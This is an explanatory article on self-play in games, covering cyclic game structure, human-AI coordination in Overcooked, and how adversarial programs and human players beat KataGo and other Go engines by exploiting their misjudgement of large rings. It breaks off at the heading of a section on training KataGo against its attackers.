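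Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. They write φ(v, w) for how well player v does against player w, for instance v's probability of winning minus one half. A game is transitive if each player v can be given a rating f(v) such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). A game is cyclic if every player's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by losses to others.

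Their "disc game" shows how badly self-play can do when a game has only the cyclic part. Each player is a point on a disc, and φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The best answer to a point on the rim is the point a quarter-turn clockwise from it. A learner that starts on the rim and always plays the best answer to its latest version therefore returns to its starting point after four steps. It never reaches the centre, which ties with every player.

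Go clearly has a large transitive part, or ratings would not work. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that this part increasingly dominates as players improve. They picture a game that people enjoy as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. The top is widest at moderate skill and narrows towards perfect play.

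"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats the next. The proof uses contrived players that spend their early moves encoding an identity number in stones on one half of the board. Each player then looks up in a table whether it should win or lose against the other's number, and plays accordingly. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the theorem doesn't show whether such cycles exist among strong players.

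Czarnecki and colleagues rely on experiments with nine games as evidence for the narrowing towards the top. For each game they generated about 1,000 players, mostly from two standard search methods set to different strengths, and sorted them into groups within which no player dominates. The groups were largest at middling strength. Their Go experiment used a 3×3 board, and even there some cycling remained among the strongest players. They did not train any player specifically to beat one strong opponent, though such players are the most likely to reveal a cycle near the top.

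Czarnecki and colleagues study an idealised game whose strategies form layers, with each strategy beating everything in the layers below. They prove that a learner keeps improving in this game if each new version beats a whole pool of earlier ones, provided the pool is about as large as the layer. A learner that starts out strong, in a narrow layer, needs only a small pool, and where there are no cycles a single opponent is enough, as in plain self-play. If Go has roughly this structure, the result helps explain why simple training methods work so well in it, though nobody knows how large Go's layers are.

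Wang and colleagues object that their results show a substantial cycle involving a superhuman player. KataGo beats human professionals, most amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. In the layered version, a defender of the spinning top cannot escape this objection by answering that the adversary is a poor player in general, and so this is not a cycle among strong players. A player in that version must be in at least as high a layer as anyone it reliably beats. The adversary must therefore be at least as high as KataGo, and the amateur at least as high as the adversary. KataGo cannot then be in a higher layer than the amateur, so all three share a layer, and a layer that includes both a superhuman engine and an ordinary amateur offers little reassurance.

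The three players are close to pure rock-paper-scissors. Suppose KataGo always beats the amateur, the amateur always beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time. If each player's rating is its average φ over the three, KataGo gets +0.01, the amateur 0 and the adversary −0.01, so the ratings explain almost none of the results. If a thousand ordinary Go players were added to the group, nearly every result would follow the ranking again. How transitive Go appears therefore depends on which players one includes, and self-play includes very few like the adversary.

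The spinning top hypothesis may still hold for play much closer to perfection than KataGo's. But given the evidence, we can no longer infer that an engine is safe from cycles because it is better than every human.

### Partners and third players

The minimax guarantee depends on one player's loss being the other's gain. This isn't true in a cooperative game, where being a best response to oneself guarantees very little. Driving on the left is a best response to others who drive on the left, and the same is true of driving on the right, but a driver from one group will crash when they meet a driver from the other. Minimax strategies in two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any two of them produce the minimax value when played against each other.

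A third player is enough to break the guarantee, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. Tossing a coin is a best response to two copies of oneself doing the same, since heads and tails both average 0. But if the other two always show heads, whether or not they planned it together, the coin-tosser is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per game on average.

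In the cooperative version of Carroll and colleagues' tiny game, the program chooses the branch where both players would get 8 if its partner played well. The partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst possible result. The researchers tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it, and serve it, which earns them both 20 points.

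For each of five kitchens, the researchers trained one agent by self-play, one within a small population of agents, and one with a model of a human partner. They built the human model by training a network to imitate people in half of about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and used the other half to build a separate model for testing. They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent.

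The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But the researchers had excluded 41 games, many of them because the participant was testing or obstructing the agent instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The advantage was much larger with the simulated human partner, perhaps because real people learned to work around the agent's habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

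Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation, that a human-like partner might help simply by exposing the agent to more varied situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this by pairing agents from separate self-play runs. They then repeated the training, starting games from positions that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself.

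| Kitchen | Score with a copy | Score with another agent | Score with another agent, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The other two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. So most of the trouble in Overcooked came from unfamiliar positions, although agents in Coordination Ring still did better with copies (269) than with other partners after the varied starts.

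Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where the partners need to understand each other. In one, only one cook can see which recipe the customer wants. Self-play agents invented private signals, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the counter, and scored 154 with copies of themselves but −55 with other agents. Varied starts raised the second score only to −17, since an agent that has seen every position can still misread a signal.

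Another remedy, suggested by Carroll and colleagues, is to vary the kitchen. Jha and colleagues trained agents by self-play across a huge range of automatically generated kitchens, then had 80 people play with these and other agents in two of the original kitchens, which the new agents had never seen. The new agents scored higher than ordinary self-play agents trained in those two kitchens. They scored lower than the best specialised method, which adds randomness to the partner's moves during training and learns to predict them, but participants rated the new agents more pleasant to work with.

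Varied surroundings don't always prevent private conventions, however. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a simple task in which both had to reach the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many different goal locations coped well with new locations but did much worse with a new partner. The researchers then trained an agent with varied partners as well, and had its network predict what would happen next, which depends partly on the partner's actions. This agent achieved the highest average score when 73 people played Overcooked with it and five others, including one trained by self-play in varied kitchens.

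## Beating KataGo with a search that models KataGo

If KataGo's play were a best response to itself, no opponent could beat it on average. Wang and colleagues showed how far KataGo falls short of this by training a program solely to beat it. They call KataGo the victim and the other program the adversary. Both look ahead with a tree search, and both use KataGo's network to choose the opponent's moves in that search. The adversary is therefore predicting its actual opponent, while KataGo is treating the adversary as a copy of itself.

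The adversary can only make legal moves. Wang and colleagues let it run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but not read the weights. Anyone who can run KataGo at home has at least this much access. The network stays fixed throughout, so KataGo does not learn from its losses.

### Training against one fixed opponent

The adversary learns through the same loop as KataGo, with two changes. The adversary plays every game against a fixed version of KataGo, which moves as it would against anyone else. The program also stores only positions where it was the adversary's turn, because training on KataGo's turns would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo. Wang and colleagues call this method victim-play.

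As a result, KataGo's value network estimates vᵖ, its expected result against a copy of itself, while the adversary's value network estimates the expected result of a game between the adversary and KataGo. If KataGo regularly mishandles some type of position, the adversary's network learns to rate that type of position as good for the adversary, even if any competent human could defend KataGo's side.

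The adversary's network is much smaller than KataGo's, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation. Wang and colleagues started it from random weights because their rules on access didn't allow copying KataGo's weights, and because they expected a random start to favor finding KataGo's weaknesses over simply becoming stronger at Go.

A player that starts from random moves loses every game to KataGo, so at first it can't learn from the results which moves were better. It can still learn from KataGo's additional training targets, such as who ends up owning each point, because these vary even among lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, in which the adversary faces weak versions of KataGo first. The KataGo project publishes its old networks, so the adversary could start against one from early in KataGo's training and move on to a later one each time it won more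 than half its games. For the main attack, the adversary worked through eleven networks playing without search. It then faced the strongest of them searching with 2 visits per move, and the number of visits doubled each time the adversary won 75% of its games, up to 131,072.

They trained two adversaries, which win in different ways. The table gives the compute used in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day.

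| Program | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's total | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 92,000 |
| Cyclic adversary | 2,223 | 14.0% | 1.0 million |
| KataGo | At least 15,881 | | 56.6 million |

The cyclic adversary needed less than 2% as many training games as KataGo. If it had needed more computation than KataGo, its wins might have shown only that longer training produces a better player. Most of the computation went to the late stages of the curriculum, when KataGo was searching heavily. A version trained with about half the final amount of computation already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

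### How the adversary searches

Wang and colleagues call their method adversarial Monte Carlo tree search. In its simplest form, a visit works like this:

- On the adversary's turns, the program uses the ordinary PUCT rule, with priors and averages from the adversary's network.
- On KataGo's turns, the program runs KataGo's policy network on the position and draws a move at random from the resulting probabilities. It does not look for KataGo's best reply.
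- Positions with KataGo to move don't count towards the averages unless the game has ended there. This fits the training, since the adversary's network never learned from KataGo's turns.

To see what the second step changes, suppose the adversary can set a trap that KataGo can escape with one simple defensive move. The adversary has no chance if KataGo plays that move, but wins 90% of the time if KataGo plays anything else. KataGo's policy network gives the defensive move a probability of 5%.

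An ordinary search looks for KataGo's best reply. Once it found the defensive move, it would send nearly all its visits there, and the trap's estimated winning chance would fall towards zero. The adversarial search sends only about one visit in twenty to the defensive move, so it values the trap at 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%, and the adversary plays it even though a sound player would not.

That estimate is correct if KataGo plays straight from its policy network. But if KataGo searches before it moves, it may find the defence more often. If it does so 40% of the time, the trap is worth only 54%, and the adversary might have done better with another move. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the search, which predict KataGo more or less closely:

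| Version | How it chooses KataGo's reply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Draws from KataGo's policy | One run of KataGo's network for each reply |
| Symmetry-averaged | Draws from KataGo's policy, averaged over rotations and reflections of the board | Up to 8 times as many runs |
| Recursive | Runs KataGo's own tree search | Multiplied by KataGo's visits per move |

The symmetry-averaged version copies the averaging that KataGo does by default when it plays without search. The recursive version reproduces KataGo's whole decision, apart from the randomness in its search, but soon requires too much computation. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, an adversary making 600 visits would need up to about 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move.

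Wang and colleagues trained both adversaries with the sampling version, using 600 visits per move. Both adversaries therefore always modeled KataGo as playing without search, even late in the curriculum, when the real KataGo was searching more than 100,000 positions per move. The researchers also suggested training a copy of KataGo's network to predict the moves KataGo makes after searching. This would take no more compute during play than sampling does, but they left it for future work.

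### The pass attack

The pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network at the time, which played without search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as strong as a weak professional.

The attack exploits the way computer Go games end. The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. Human players would remove the scattered stones as dead, and KataGo would win easily. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo needs to capture those stones before the game ends. It passes without doing so, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for most of the area around the stones it left.

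KataGo's network was badly wrong about these positions. In a sample of 250 games, it gave KataGo a winning chance of over 99.5% after KataGo's last move and predicted a win by 135 points on average, but KataGo won only three of the games. The adversary's much smaller network gave the adversary a 98.6% chance of winning, close to the 98.8% of games it won. A network can therefore learn to evaluate these positions accurately if its training games contain them.

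KataGo lost through a mistake by its own standards, though the mistake reveals little about its judgement in the rest of the game. Wang and colleagues answer the objection that it lost on a technicality, because it was playing by human conventions, by pointing out that they had switched off its settings for human-style play and that it had trained under the rules they used. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and Wu estimated that this rule set or close variants made up between a few per cent and 20% of its training games.

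A small amount of search also stops the attack. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, the pass adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and with 32 visits KataGo was safe. This is probably because the search can look ahead to both sides passing, which ends the game, and then use the real score instead of the network's estimate.

At 8 visits, though, much of KataGo's improvement came from the adversary predicting its moves wrongly. With the recursive search, which correctly predicted an opponent with 8 visits, the adversary won 88% of its games. At 16 visits it won only 8% even with the recursive search, so KataGo had mostly stopped making the mistake at that level of search.

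Wang and colleagues then blocked the attack with a rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against this protected KataGo. The researchers trained a new adversary from scratch against the protected version, and it learned the cyclic attack.

### A game with the cyclic attack

The cyclic adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a ring. A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which the adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

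White's opening moves were poor. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead, because it could not make two eyes. White played most of its other stones close to the edges, leaving the centre to KataGo. KataGo closed in on the dead group and formed a connected ring of stones around it.

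From move 74, White spent more than 100 moves building a second wall around the outside of the ring. The ring itself was now in danger, caught between the white stones inside it and the wall outside. KataGo kept playing elsewhere. The expert suspected that KataGo ignored White's moves in the centre because its own strength there made them look harmless.

Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with a simple move that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found. White's move 189 closed the last way out. KataGo lost the whole ring, including the points its stones had occupied, and White's supposedly dead stones inside were now safe. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

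White's plan made sense only against an opponent that would leave the ring undefended for so long. A good human player would have defended it, and White would have given up most of the board for nothing.

### Giving KataGo more search

KataGo at 4,096 visits is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but the cyclic adversary still beat it nearly every time. The adversary made 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

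| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

The matches without the passing rule show that the adversary was not exploiting the rule itself. This needed checking because the rule creates a new weakness. In some positions, moving would hurt whichever side did it, and the rule forces KataGo to move when it should pass.

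Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move, and that at 512 it is more than 600 Elo above the top-ranked human. They got these figures by chaining results between different engines, which assumes that strength is transitive. Their own attack gives reason to doubt that assumption, but KataGo's estimated lead at 4,096 visits is large enough that it could be far off and KataGo would still be superhuman.

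The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 69% to 91% at a million visits and 58% to 84% at ten million. The games don't establish that the last tenfold increase helped, but they do show that a million visits is better than 4,096. KataGo also had to split these large searches across many parallel threads, which usually makes a search somewhat weaker for the same number of visits. Even so, ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and KataGo still lost most of its games to an opponent that searched about one 17,000th as much.

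The adversary did best with a search of 128 to 600 visits. Going beyond 600 did not help and may have hurt its performance.

The team's expert tested whether more search improves KataGo's judgement. The expert took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the cyclic adversary, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. More search clearly helped KataGo, which found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

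But the adversary learned to set deeper traps as it trained. After about 220 million training steps, it reliably beat KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups, often immediately after KataGo's mistake. With 4,096 visits, KataGo could see far enough ahead to avoid this and won almost every game. The adversary began to use rings in most of its games at around 270 million steps, but it took until nearly 500 million to win consistently against search. By then, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came more moves before the capture. The gap averaged 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the earlier version against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the final version against KataGo at ten million visits. The expert also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

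### When a better model of KataGo helps

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, partly because KataGo plays better. The extra search also makes KataGo's moves differ more from those its policy network suggests, so the sampling version's predictions get worse.

Wang and colleagues found this in the games at a million visits. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games. In five of those losses, it had trapped a ring and was winning, but then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. They went back to the last winning position in each of the five games and tried the recursive search with different numbers of simulated visits for KataGo. With ten simulated visits, the adversary found a winning move in two of the positions. With 100, it found one in a third position. The fourth position took 10,000 visits and the fifth took 100,000.

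If the adversary had gone on to win all five games, its score would have been 92% instead of 82%. Even a rough simulation of KataGo would have recovered some of those points with little extra compute. Simulating KataGo with 100 visits adds around 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, while KataGo was using a million per move.

In four of ten other lost games, played against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but didn't. Some of these mistakes also came from predicting the moves of a KataGo without search. If the adversary's search predicts that KataGo won't defend, the adversary may delay the capture, and the real KataGo then defends in time.

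The more accurate versions didn't always win more games. Averaging over symmetries made no difference. An earlier cyclic adversary did much better with the recursive search, winning every test game, than with the prediction that took less compute. The final adversary didn't benefit from the recursive search in tests against KataGo with up to 128 visits, because it already won nearly every game with simple sampling. A more accurate model seems to help when search changes KataGo's replies and the adversary isn't already winning nearly every game.

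All these comparisons are between searches that predict KataGo's moves in some way. Wang and colleagues didn't test an adversary that had trained against KataGo but whose search treated KataGo as a copy of the adversary. So it is unclear how much of the success comes from the modified search and how much from the network's training on a million games against KataGo. The training alone might be enough to teach an engine to aim for rings.

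### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues, in a paper first posted in April 2020, used nearly the same search against a DeepMind replica of AlphaZero. Their method of estimating exploitability also covers poker, where the search must infer which cards the opponent might hold. Go has no hidden information, so the method reduces to a tree search that uses AlphaZero's policy network for AlphaZero's moves. The replica made 800 visits per move, so this search also modelled a weaker opponent than the one it faced.

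Timbers and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of two versions of AlphaZero. One version trained its value network on the final results of games, as usual, and the other on the engine's own evaluation 25 moves later. The second version was stronger in a direct match, where the usual version won only 23% of the games, but it was also easier to exploit. The attacker won about 40% of its games against the stronger version and only about 20% against the weaker one.

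The attack improved considerably when the attacker trained on a curriculum, first against AlphaZero with 1 visit, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report results of around 90%, but don't say in the text how much AlphaZero was searching. Wang and colleagues read the published training curves as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 visits.

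The replica that this attack defeated is private and has never played a human or KataGo, so its strength is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with three other opponents, and their estimates ranged from about the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human. KataGo, which their own attack defeated, is clearly superhuman by a wide margin at the settings they used. Because KataGo is public, many other people were also able to confirm the weakness themselves.

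Together, the two attacks make it less likely that the problem comes from something peculiar to KataGo's training. Both teams took an engine trained by self-play, held it fixed, and found that a program that could roughly predict its moves could learn to beat it.

### Opponents that don't play like KataGo

The adversaries are poor Go players. One of the researchers, a beginner, beat the pass adversary overwhelmingly and won two games against the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games against the public and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, typical of a novice.

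In those games, the adversary's search predicted that its human opponents would move like KataGo without search, so some of its losses might be due to the wrong opponent model. Wang and colleagues doubt that a correct model would have helped much, because the attack doesn't even work on every version of KataGo.

The cyclic adversary does well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but much worse against one from very early in training. The early network is a far weaker player, and the team's expert did not think it understood the danger any better. It often makes unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happen to save the group under attack. A stronger network uses those turns to gain points elsewhere, and the adversary relies on this.

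Wang and colleagues also matched the cyclic adversary against two other superhuman engines, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaGo Zero's design, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted both opponents' replies. Even the best human players almost never beat engines this strong, so a few wins suggest that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share KataGo's weakness. The low win rates could mean that they have it in a milder form, or that the adversary had learned to trap KataGo in particular.

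### People who learned the attack

Human players have since beaten both engines with the same strategy, which favours the second explanation. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and carried it out without a computer. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on KGS, a customised KataGo unconnected with the team. Other players have used the attack successfully against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

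Human attackers follow the same plan as the adversary. While they build the trap, they have to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

The expert also won after giving the KGS program handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A professional who received nine stones would almost certainly beat any human or program. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, playing normally, needed to receive two stones to win his 2026 match against KataGo.

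These human attackers couldn't run KataGo's network in their heads. They knew little more about the engine than that it would treat a ring as safe until it was too late, but that was enough. Because this was true of several engines, the attackers could adjust to each one's replies better than a program that always expected KataGo's moves.

Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described a similar method in a livestream in August 2026. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (2026), from the Chinese business news account 三言财经, reports his claim that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". He said researchers had first used a very weak program against a strong one, and then found that humans could do the same. The human plays messy moves, the engine follows along, and its position gradually collapses, even if it began with a nine-stone handicap. Ke added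 that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the flaw.

Ke was almost certainly talking about the cyclic attack or something close to it. The article names no current engine he has beaten this way, so his remarks are weak evidence about the latest ones. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since AlphaGo also learned its evaluations from self-play, but DeepMind never released the program, so nobody outside the company can test the claim.

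Messy play is not enough by itself, however, because a player has to choose bad moves that KataGo will fail to punish. Wang and colleagues also tested some simple opponents against KataGo, including one that plays random legal moves, one that plays randomly around the edge of the board, and one that mirrors KataGo's moves. The edge player won 45% of its games as White when KataGo didn't search, mostly because of the points White receives as komi. When KataGo searched with as few as four visits per move, none of these opponents did well.

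## Is the assumption to blame for KataGo's blind spot?

KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because its network misjudges large rings of stones. It is less clear why the network learned to do this. The cause may be that it trained against copies of itself, that its design makes rings hard to evaluate, or that its training games contained too few rings. Researchers have tried three kinds of defence since the attack appeared. New attacks beat all three, but each defence tested one of these explanations.

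### A mistake about the board

Because Go has no hidden information, each position s has a true value v\*(s) that doesn't depend on who is playing. If KataGo's network rated rings correctly, the search would defend them in time against any opponent, without any information about that opponent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a human amateur can defend against their attacks virtually every time. Usually the defender captures the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring, which is easy because the inside stones have few liberties. The amateur has to notice the danger but doesn't have to predict how this particular attacker will play. Tseng and colleagues base a standard for engines on what people can do. An engine fails it if a person of ordinary skill, taking over for some moves without the benefit of hindsight,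 would consistently win games that the engine loses. None of the engines they tested meets the standard.

KataGo's estimates showed a near-certain win until shortly before the capture, which also suggests an error about the board. Wang and colleagues compared these estimates with the actual results at each stage of the game. In the games that the adversary won, the estimates were much less accurate than in self-play for most of the game, and became nearly as accurate only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

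The ring shape seems to trigger the error. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differ by only one or two stones. The change breaks the ring but doesn't affect the best move, the safety of any group or which player is ahead. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In a similar test, Wu opened the ring but kept the stones inside it surrounded, and the misjudgement disappeared, so the surrounded stones alone can't explain the error.

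Wang and colleagues then looked for the error inside the network by comparing its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. When they broke a ring by changing one stone, two or three of these channels changed across the whole board. The same channels changed when they kept the ring and switched to a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. These channels showed nothing unusual in a control test, where they changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken.

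Layer 26 therefore responds strongly to rings, but Wang and colleagues note that its channels may not be the root cause of the error. The error may start earlier, since the networks trained on rings began to differ clearly from the older ones at around layer 21.

None of this rules out the same-player assumption as a cause. The value network's mistake about rings could have arisen in two ways. The network might correctly predict that a copy would leave the ring alone, but that prediction is wrong for an opponent who attacks it. Or it might be wrong even about games between copies, because so few of its training games contained rings.

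### Counting liberties round a ring

Wu gave a more specific explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. It starts with KataGo's network, which was convolutional at the time. In each layer of such a network, a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers to reach it.

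Wu suggests that the network uses these steps to add up a group's liberties. Suppose a stone receives a count of three liberties from the stones to its east and has one more liberty directly to its north. It passes a count of four to its western neighbour. On a line of stones, or a group with branches, each count stops growing when it reaches an end. A ring has no end, so the count keeps going round and includes the same liberties again.

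Suppose a ring of 16 stones has five liberties. After 16 steps, a count travelling clockwise has gone round once and reached five, which is correct. After 32 steps, it has gone round twice and reached ten. A group with ten liberties is in much less danger than one with five, so the network rates the ring as safe.

Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble. A few layers are enough to cover the whole ring, and small rings are common in the training games. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason appear in fewer than 0.1% of games. A counting method that fails only on large rings is therefore almost always right, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method that tracks which stones it has already counted.

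In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, the user luigi quotes a post in which Wu suggests that the network might also count eyes several times. This possibility matters because KataGo doesn't rely entirely on its own counting of liberties. Wu's 2019 paper lists hand-coded inputs that mark every group with one, two or three liberties. These inputs would flag a ring that is close to capture, but not one that still has six liberties and no way to get more.

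Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right, though he had no direct evidence of the counting method itself. He had also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method, and all three badly misjudged rings. All three are convolutional and learned by self-play, so their failures fit both explanations. Wu said he had no idea whether transformers would do better.

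Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go engine with a vision transformer, a network in which a single layer can combine information from the whole board, so information about a ring doesn't have to travel round it stone by stone. The engine started from random weights and learned only from its own self-play games. They estimate that with 32,768 visits per move it plays at about the level of the best humans. It won two of three games against professionals.

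The transformer engine has the same weakness as KataGo. The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The team's Go expert also beat the engine at that setting with a cyclic attack of his own.

Even on a small board, a ring can mislead the transformer engine. Tseng and colleagues constructed an 11×11 position with a ring in which Black is winning. With 512 visits, the engine gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. More search helped in this case, lowering the estimate for the original position to 6.5% with 2,048 visits.

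The project's page on the experiment, *Vision transformer*, concludes that convolutional networks are not the root cause. They aren't necessary for the weakness, but they may make it somewhat worse. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network by the same method, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. They also mention that another team's hybrid of the two designs was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. Their own transformer had only 16 layers, and they don't rule out that a much deeper one would resist the attack, although the 16-layer network's failures on small boards make that less likely.

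The experiment doesn't refute Wu's broader argument, because a transformer can also learn a shortcut that works in more than 99.9% of games, even if it isn't the one he described. The next step is to test whether a network can learn the right rule if it trains on more rings.

### Adding rings to the training games

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. He included similar positions in which the ring had different numbers of liberties, so that the network would have to learn how that number mattered. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

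This worked well against the attack Wu knew about. Wang and colleagues found that by May 2023 their original adversary won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 when KataGo made 1,600 visits per move. They then trained the adversary further, for 1,155 GPU-days, and it started winning again with a slightly different cyclic attack.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the contest with two later networks. The first, from December 2023, had done more than three times as much training on rings as the May 2023 network. The researchers trained two adversaries against it, a "continuous adversary", whose opponent they kept updating to KataGo's latest network, and a "gift adversary". Only the continuous adversary uses a cyclic attack. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training, and by May the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen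 from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary no longer won at all at 512 visits. The researchers then trained a "big adversary", which builds a larger, elongated ring, to beat the May 2024 network.

All the adversaries made 600 visits per move:

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original, after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
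| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

The win rates at 4,096 visits show that a year and a half of practice on rings had not removed KataGo's blind spot. Their rise doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries had different amounts and kinds of training. The big adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of extra training, starting from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. Its attack is also fairly easy to copy. The team's expert used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, whereas the continuous adversary's attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

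A shortage of rings can't be the whole explanation if a few tenths of a per cent of games is enough to make up for it. KataGo learned to handle the rings it practised on, but not rings in general. A human who knows how to defend against one cyclic attack can almost certainly defend against the others.

KataGo's old evaluations of ring positions were probably wrong even for games between copies of itself. KataGo still plays both sides in the training games that start from these positions. If the copies had always left the rings alone, the results would have confirmed the old evaluations. Instead, Wu reported that the network's predictions for many of these positions shifted dramatically within two months.

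Wang and colleagues describe another position in which playing a copy exposes KataGo's mistakes. They built it by hand, and it would hardly occur in a real game. Black can always win simply by connecting two black groups whenever White threatens to separate them. KataGo still loses 40% of the time as Black against itself, because Black has to answer every threat correctly over a long sequence.

Once a game has reached the right position, a copy of the engine can play well enough to reveal a mistake. Ordinary self-play rarely reaches such positions because neither side has learned to aim for them.

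### A weakness that has nothing to do with rings

The gift adversary exploits a different mistake. It sets up a position in which KataGo plays a needless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but this would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the "superko" rule forbids. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead then survives, which turns the game in the adversary's favor. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

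Miscounting around a ring can't explain this weakness. Training on rings didn't create it either, since Wu found that older networks also misjudged the gift adversary's positions. It is less serious than the cyclic weakness, because the trap is only a few moves deep and search usually finds it. The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo makes more than about 1,000 visits. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which their expert carried out the attack by hand against KataGo playing without search, but he failed when KataGo used 256 and 512 visits.

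The gift attack suggests that rings are one of several things KataGo judges poorly, and that training an adversary is an effective way to find the others.

### Training KataGo against its attackers

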